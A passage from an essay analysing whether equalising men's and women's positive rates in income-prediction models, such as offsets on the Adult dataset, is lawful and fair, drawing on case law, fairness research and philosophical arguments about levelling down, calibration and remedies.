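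Scholars disagree more about what a company may do after it finds a gap. Kroll, Huey and colleagues warned in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that Ricci could make it risky to correct a system after seeing its results, and advised designers to deal with discrimination in advance. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that Ricci concerned firefighters who had already taken an exam and relied on the announced rules, whereas a company that changes its model for future applicants takes nothing from those who have already passed. Her reading fits the facts of Ricci well, but it protects revisions to the model, not a separate cutoff for each sex.

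In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim criticises scholars who begin by asking whether a race-aware design qualifies as affirmative action, because that question assumes the design discriminates against white people. Building a model involves many choices, such as what to predict, which records to use and which errors matter most, and no applicant has a right to a particular version of the model. Replacing a prediction target that understates women's ability, for instance, would remove a disadvantage without giving anyone a bonus for being a woman. Only designs that do discriminate need the justification that affirmative action requires.

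Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that the law does not always forbid using a protected characteristic inside a model. A model could use it, for instance, to decide how much weight to give a fact that predicts better in one group than in the other, as Dwork and colleagues' separate models do. Her argument is strongest where the aim is accuracy, so it offers little support for an offset that lowers accuracy to equalise positive rates. In US credit, Regulation B's ban on considering sex is a serious obstacle to either design.

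The practice in the third row of the table is the hardest to classify. The finished model does not use sex, but the designer has chosen its weights to move more women above the threshold. A court that looks mainly at how the model treats each applicant would probably accept it more readily than a court that asks why the designer chose those weights.

Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), accepts the affirmative action framework and concludes that both Title VII and the Constitution permit some race-aware design. His argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. That decision did not concern sex or overrule *Johnson*, but employers can no longer assume the Court will read its older affirmative action cases generously.

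Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were already more doubtful in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), expecting courts to treat many fairness corrections as unlawful affirmative action, especially those that give a group a fixed numerical advantage. They saw a firmer basis in government-contracting cases, where courts have allowed numerical preferences to remedy discrimination that the government itself took part in. Under that approach, the size of the correction must match the organisation's own responsibility for the gap. A bank that had unfairly refused women in the past could perhaps justify some adjustment, but one that only serves customers with unequal incomes could justify little or none.

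## Is the adjustment a fair remedy?

On the Adult dataset, the offset overrides an accurate record for the sake of a fairer result, rather than correcting a biased one. The men in the file did earn more than $50,000 almost three times as often as the women. Anyone who defends the offset therefore has to show that accurate labels can lead to unfair decisions, and that changing the labels is a good way to prevent them.

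### Biased records and unequal facts

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes two sources of a gap between groups. Measurement bias makes the groups look more different in the data than they are. With "life's bias", people born with the same potential actually develop different abilities because of their schooling, their parents' money or the way others treat them.

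In an example from the researcher Reuben Binns, a bank's records show that women have repaid loans less reliably than men. If lenders have allowed men more time to pay, the records exaggerate the difference, which is measurement bias. If more of the women than the men are single parents and find repayment harder as a result, the records are accurate and the gap comes from life's bias.

Arrest records are a clearer case of measurement bias. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a group whose members are more likely than others to be arrested for the same crime. A model trained on arrests overestimates how often that group reoffends. If the groups reoffend equally often, equal positive rates reflect actual reoffending better than the arrest records do.

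Souverain, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implementing Fairness* that an income label records a fact, whether somebody earns more than $50,000. The German credit dataset instead labels people as good or bad risks, and whoever made those judgements may have favoured men.

An accurate income record can still be a biased measure of something else. If an employer pays women less than men for the same work, income understates how well the women work. A recruiter who used predicted income to judge ability would then underrate those women, and an offset might reduce the error. A lender who only wants to know applicants' incomes would not have this problem, because the underpaid women do earn less.

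### The case for adjusting accurate labels

A woman whose employer underpays her is no more responsible for her low income than she would be for a clerk's mistake in recording it. Hertweck and colleagues argue from this similarity that if it is unfair to refuse her a loan because of somebody else's error, it seems just as unfair to refuse her because of somebody else's injustice. On this view, a decision-maker should equalise two groups' positive rates when the groups have the same potential at birth and either measurement bias or an unjust form of life's bias has separated them.

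Philosophers also discuss a duty not to compound injustice. A bank that turns this woman down adds to her disadvantage, even though it did not cause her low pay. The refusal may also help keep the pay gap in place if a loan would have let her start a business or finish a degree.

*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues more cautiously that when unequal base rates result from past mistreatment, they may be a poor guide to decisions, and equal positive rates may be fairer. But it recommends first finding out why the base rates differ, then building those reasons into the model as far as possible.

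That advice matters because an offset helps people according to how close they are to the threshold, regardless of what they have suffered. In the invented population, Correction B gives the label to the 20 women who score 0.4. The 240 women who score 0.05 gain nothing, although they probably include most of those hurt by low pay, poor schooling or interrupted careers. A man who grew up in poverty also gains nothing and may lose the label.

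Hertweck and colleagues reject their own rule because of two counterexamples. In one, discrimination has forced many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop a painful disorder that shortens life. Treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows which babies need it. Although injustice caused the gap between the groups, nobody has a reason to want equal treatment rates, because equalising them would mean leaving some sick babies untreated or giving healthy ones migraines.

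The other example involves no injustice. After a flood, rescue drones save more lives in a crowded city than in its suburbs. A system that saved as many people as possible would give the group that mostly lives in the city perhaps ten times the other group's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, even if fewer people are saved, though they consider this example less conclusive than the medical one.

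A loan, like the medical treatment, suits some people and harms others, such as those who can't repay it. Equal rates would make more sense for something that everybody needs and can benefit from equally, such as rescue from a flood, but few uses of an income label are like that.

### Equal treatment and accurate treatment

Under Correction B, a man and a woman who both score 0.4 get different labels. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe this as a conflict with individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. One version requires that a person's prediction change little or not at all if only the recorded sex changes. Correction B fails this test for 120 of the 900 people in the invented population. The 60 men at 0.4 and the 40 men at 0.55 would get the label if recorded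 as women with the same scores, and the 20 women at 0.4 would lose it if recorded as men.

The objection depends on what makes two people similar. Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that individual fairness can perpetuate inequality if the measure of similarity reflects past bias. A woman who scores 0.4 despite discrimination might be as talented as a man who scores 0.55. But the scores do not show this, and applying the offset to every woman assumes it is true of all of them, including those whom discrimination never held back. For a lender who cares only about income, two people with the same calibrated score are similar in the relevant way.

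People may also have a claim to an accurate prediction. Kuppler and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, argue that everyone should have the same chance of an error, because there is no obvious reason why some people should deserve more errors than others. Applied to the sexes as groups, the principle has an awkward result:

| | Men mislabelled | Women mislabelled | Difference (points) |
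|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.5% | 10.3% | 7.2 |
| Correction A | 17.5% | 14.3% | 3.2 |
| Correction B | 18.2% | 11.7% | 6.5 |

Correction A more than halves the difference, but only by making more mistakes about women. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise Kuppler and colleagues for ignoring the harm that extra errors do to the group that had fewer. Their criticism seems right, because an applicant has a stronger claim to the most accurate prediction the bank can reasonably make than to one as inaccurate as everybody else's. By that standard both corrections make matters worse, although a woman may benefit if an error gets her a loan.

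### Do shorter working hours justify the gap?

Women in the Adult dataset work fewer hours a week than men on average. Komiyama and Shimao (2017), in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, warn that equalising men's and women's wages regardless of hours would leave men with lower pay per hour, which they call reverse discrimination. Their method removes the part of most columns that sex predicts, but lets a designer leave some "explanatory" columns, such as hours, unchanged, so any gap between men and women that those columns explain can remain.

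An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose twice as large a share of men as of women work long hours, and the designer equalises the rates only between men and women with similar hours:

| | Share working long hours | Labelled, long hours | Labelled, short hours | Labelled overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| Women before correction | 30% | 30% | 5% | 12.5% |
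| Women after correction | 30% | 40% | 10% | 19% |

The overall gap falls from 15.5 percentage points to 9, and differences in hours worked explain all of the remaining gap. This is called conditional demographic parity. An ordinary offset would remove those 9 points too.

However, explaining a gap does not justify it. Some women work short hours because they prefer to, and others because they do most of the childcare or because their employers offer nothing else. The Adult dataset records the hours but not the reasons for them. Occupation is even harder to treat as a free choice, because an employer also has to agree to hire the person.

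More generally, Hertweck and colleagues doubt that every influence beyond individuals' control is unjust. Some philosophers argue, for example, that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. So a difference between men's and women's choices isn't necessarily unjust, even though, if both sexes have the same potential, a large-scale difference seems unlikely to arise by chance and probably comes from something individuals don't control.

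Theories of justice can disagree about whether a difference in working hours is fair, and census data cannot show which theory is right. Luck egalitarians accept an inequality only if it results from choices for which people are responsible. John Rawls also accepted inequalities that come from talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that society's institutions do as much as possible for its worst-off members.

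How the label is used matters here too. Hours worked are clearly relevant to an employer setting pay, the case that worries Komiyama and Shimao. A lender deciding whether someone can afford repayments cares about total income, whether it was earned in 20 hours or 50.

### Would the applicant have done better as the other sex?

Some philosophers judge a model mainly by whether a score means the same thing in each group. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen quotes Brian Hedden's (2021) conclusion that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion in the literature that fairness requires. Lippert-Rasmussen also presents Robert Long's argument that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair.

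Long asks whether a person would have had any reason to prefer belonging to the other group. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated some black defendants as high-risk. It did not use race, so white defendants with the same records would have received the same ratings. Long concludes that the unequal error rates give these black defendants no complaint about the procedure.

Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the same reasoning undermines the demand for calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women who apply for a job. Because of past sexism, only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified.

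The committee's approval is therefore right for 84% of the men and 27% of the women. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this is not an unfair bias against men, because no man would have done better as a woman with the same application. He finds no good reason to judge courts differently from employers, so he concludes that fairness does not require calibration in either setting. In principle, he would allow adjustments that equalise error rates but worsen calibration, but he does not claim that courts should make them once crime prevention and other concerns are considered.

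Long's example gives little support for requiring equal positive rates. The committee approves 39% of the men and 13% of the women, so the women's rate is 34% of the men's, yet Long finds nothing unfair in how the committee works. His reasoning also counts against an offset. Under Correction B, the man who scores 0.55 is denied a label that a woman with the same score would get, so he has the kind of complaint that Long recognises. Before the correction, no woman could make that complaint about a model that ignored sex.

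But Long changes only the person's group and leaves the rest of the record as it is. A woman whose employer promoted men ahead of her would have had a different record if she had been a man. Comparing her with a man who has the same record can show that the bank treats her consistently, but it can't show whether she had a fair chance to build a good record, because the injustice happened before she applied.

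### Should people's true incomes limit the correction?

Souverain and colleagues prefer corrections that take people's true incomes into account. Their main experiment concerns age, not sex. They used Adult to train a model that labelled far fewer people aged 17 to 29 as high earners than people aged 29 to 37, and then asked their program, FairDream, to equalise the positive rates:

| | Aged 17–29, before and after | Aged 29–37, before and after |
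|---|---|---|
| Positive rate | 12% → 16% | 66% → 59% |
| True positive rate | 68% → 89% | 90% → 88% |
| False positive rate | 2% → 3% | 20% → 4% |

FairDream left most of the gap in positive rates but almost equalised the error rates. It gives some people's errors more weight during training, in this case eight times as much for the younger group. Wrongly calling a young person a high earner also counts as an error, so the model learned to find more of the young high earners without labelling many other young people as high earners.

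Souverain and colleagues count 453 high earners under 29 in the whole dataset but 547 in the younger group of their test results. Because of this discrepancy, the table is a more reliable guide to how FairDream behaves than to the size of its benefits.

In a comparison of men and women using a random forest, FairDream raised women's true positive rate from 18% to 83%, while men's fell from 80% to 76%. GridSearch, a rival method also set to equalise positive rates, labelled every woman a high earner. GridSearch's failure in this experiment is weak evidence about offsets, which have equalised the rates on the Adult dataset with a loss of three to four points of accuracy.

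Souverain and colleagues also draw the moral conclusion that predictions about matters of fact should respect the facts. They argue that someone who wants equal positive rates despite very different base rates may be making a well-known statistical mistake called base-rate neglect. They accept that the facts may be unjust, but doubt that relabelling people is an effective way to change incomes. They would reserve equal positive rates for cases where the label involves judgement and someone also has the means to change the real outcomes.

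Anyone who believes the corrected labels can fairly be accused of base-rate neglect. The charge doesn't apply to a bank that knows what its applicants probably earn and chooses to lend to some of the lower earners anyway, because it isn't mistaken about their incomes. But the practical warning still applies to that bank. If income largely determines who can repay, the additional borrowers are more likely to default.

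### Taking the label from men

Correction B removes the high-earner label from 40 men, 22 of whom really are high earners. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to "levelling down", making one group worse off without directly benefiting another. They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult dataset, with decision trees of up to 10 successive splits instead of 4. Equalising the positive rates raised women's rate and lowered men's.

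This happens because both sexes have borderline labels, and changing those reduces accuracy the least. Researchers often report only the remaining gap, so readers can't tell whether it narrowed because women gained or because men lost.

Philosophers use levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Someone who values equality this way would have to say that abolishing public housing is an improvement in one respect, since nobody would then have more of it than anybody else. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by also caring about welfare.

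The number of loans the bank can make determines whether the objection applies to Correction B. The lower threshold for women gives 20 of them the label, whether or not the men's threshold rises. If the bank has enough money for everybody, turning the 40 men away helps no woman and only makes two percentages match. It is hard to see how the bank could justify that to the men. Correction A avoids the problem because no man loses the label.

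When loans are scarce, on the other hand, someone always has to go without. If the bank can make exactly 140 loans, equalising the rates moves about 27 of them from men to women. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count such transfers as levelling down, because the women benefit directly. Scarcity doesn't fully justify Correction B, however, because the bank then makes only 120 loans. It refuses 40 men in order to lend to 20 women, and leaves the money for the other 20 loans unspent.

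A transfer still needs a justification. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some losses for an advantaged group when an unjustified advantage is removed. Their example is American colleges, which have long spent far more on men's sport than on women's. Few colleges could afford to raise everyone to the level of the best-funded men's teams. Mittelstadt and colleagues reject levelling down for basic rights, such as voting, and for goods like accurate cancer screening, where one patient's test can be improved without making another's worse. A limited loan fund is closer to the sports budget, but the bank would still have to show that men's advantage in getting loans is unjustified.

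They also argue that levelling down can harm the people who asked for equality. When Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them all. Black residents gained no pool, and the city showed that it would rather have no pools than share them. Benton County, Oregon, had a better reason to level down when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, because it did so temporarily and to support the couples whom the law excluded. A bank that turned away creditworthy men just to pass an audit could not claim that it was doing so to support women.

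Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates for each group instead. In the invented population, a minimum positive rate of 13.3% would give the label to the 20 women who score 0.4 without changing any man's label, and there would be only four fewer correct labels. A minimum of 20% would produce Correction A. Somebody still has to decide how high the minimum should be, and a higher one gives the label to more people who aren't high earners.

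### Does the label help the people who get it?

So far, a high-income prediction has been something people want. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, note that the value of an income prediction to a person depends on whether it affects credit or taxes. If a welfare office paid a benefit to people predicted to be low earners, Correction A would take it from 40 women, 26 of whom really are low earners. Correction B would take it from 20 women, including 12 low earners, and pay it to 40 men, 22 of whom earn more than $50,000.

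*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) summarises a 2018 study by Liu, Dean and colleagues, which showed that a correction intended to protect a group can hurt it in the long run. For instance, if people get loans they can't repay because they were wrongly labelled, their credit histories can suffer.

If a repaid loan leaves a woman one unit better off and a default leaves her two units worse off, she gains on average only when her chance of repaying is above two thirds. A woman with a 40% chance of being a high earner may well have a much higher than 40% chance of repaying a small loan, but her income score does not show this. Whether lending to more women will break a cycle of low pay depends on how many of them can repay.

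Equal rates can also make people in every group worse off. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrate this with diabetes screening, using US health survey data on 18,000 patients. They assume screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%, which includes 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. Screening the riskiest 85% of every group would include white patients with a risk of only about 1% and leave out Asian patients with a risk of up to about 2.5%. Some white patients would be tested even though their risk is too low to justify it, and some Asian patients would miss a test they need.

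That example has no limit on the number of tests. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulate a city with $10,000 to spend on rides for people with court dates. Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Maximizing appearances produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to black residents. Giving black residents half of the rides produces 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not think either choice is uniquely correct. A bank with a limited fund is in a similar position, and could reasonably accept a slightly lower return to lend to more women.

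Equal approval rates may not equalise the amounts people receive. Pichler and colleagues simulated two groups with the same incomes, one of which asked for loans that were $50,000 larger. Equalising the approval rates widened the gap in the average amount lent. A correction aimed at the amounts closed the gap and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. If men ask a bank for larger loans than women do, equal approval rates could still leave women with much less of the money.

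### Equal rates overall, wider gaps within a group

Alabdulmohsin used three kinds of model to equalise the positive rates for men and women across the Adult dataset, then compared the sexes within each racial group. The gap between American Indian men and women grew with all three models.

An overall offset can reverse the gap between men and women in some racial groups because it gives every woman the same advantage, whatever the gap in her own group. Suppose a model labels 10% of the men and 9% of the women in one group as high earners. An offset chosen for the whole population might change those rates to 7% and 16%, turning a one-point gap in men's favour into a nine-point gap in women's favour.

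Some of Alabdulmohsin's figures look odd, so the finding is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is. The random forest had an error rate of about 34% before correction, although labelling nobody a high earner would be wrong for only 24% of the people in Adult. Women made up 47% of those it labelled as high earners, whereas in other experiments on Adult, models labelled far fewer women than men as high earners. American Indians are only about 1% of the dataset, so chance could have a large effect on their results.

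Equalising the rates separately within each racial group solved the problem in this experiment and hardly affected accuracy. But Alabdulmohsin also proves that, except in trivial cases, no rule can equalise the rates within every possible subgroup, so a designer has to choose which subgroups matter. Race may not be the most important division. An offset that equalised the rates within every racial group could still help married women much more than single mothers.

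### Changing the decision or the pay instead

A woman who earns $40,000 still earns $40,000 after a model labels her a high earner. If the aim is to repair an injustice, the most direct remedy depends on what caused the gap:

| Cause of the gap | What an offset does | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders overlooked men's late payments | Helps women near the threshold, whether or not their records are wrong | Correct the payment records |
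| Employers pay women less for the same work | Changes the label and leaves the pay as it is | Raise the women's pay |
| Childcare limits the hours women can work | Changes the label and leaves the hours as they are | Provide affordable childcare or more flexible jobs |
| A bank demands a higher income than borrowers need | Relaxes the requirement for women only | Lower the requirement for everybody |

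A welfare office can often take the simpler option of asking applicants for proof of their income instead of predicting it. This would prevent both kinds of mistake that Correction B causes, which are denying the benefit to poor women and paying it to well-off men.

The best argument for letting a bank change the decisions it controls is that it can't raise its applicants' wages or look after their children. But it can check whether income is the right thing to predict. Souverain and colleagues suggest testing a new way of allocating loans or other goods on real people before adopting it widely. The bank could lend for a trial period to some of the men and women who score between 0.3 and 0.5, and record who repays. If most repay, it has a good reason to lower its threshold for both sexes. If most of the women default, an offset would have left them with debt as well as low pay.
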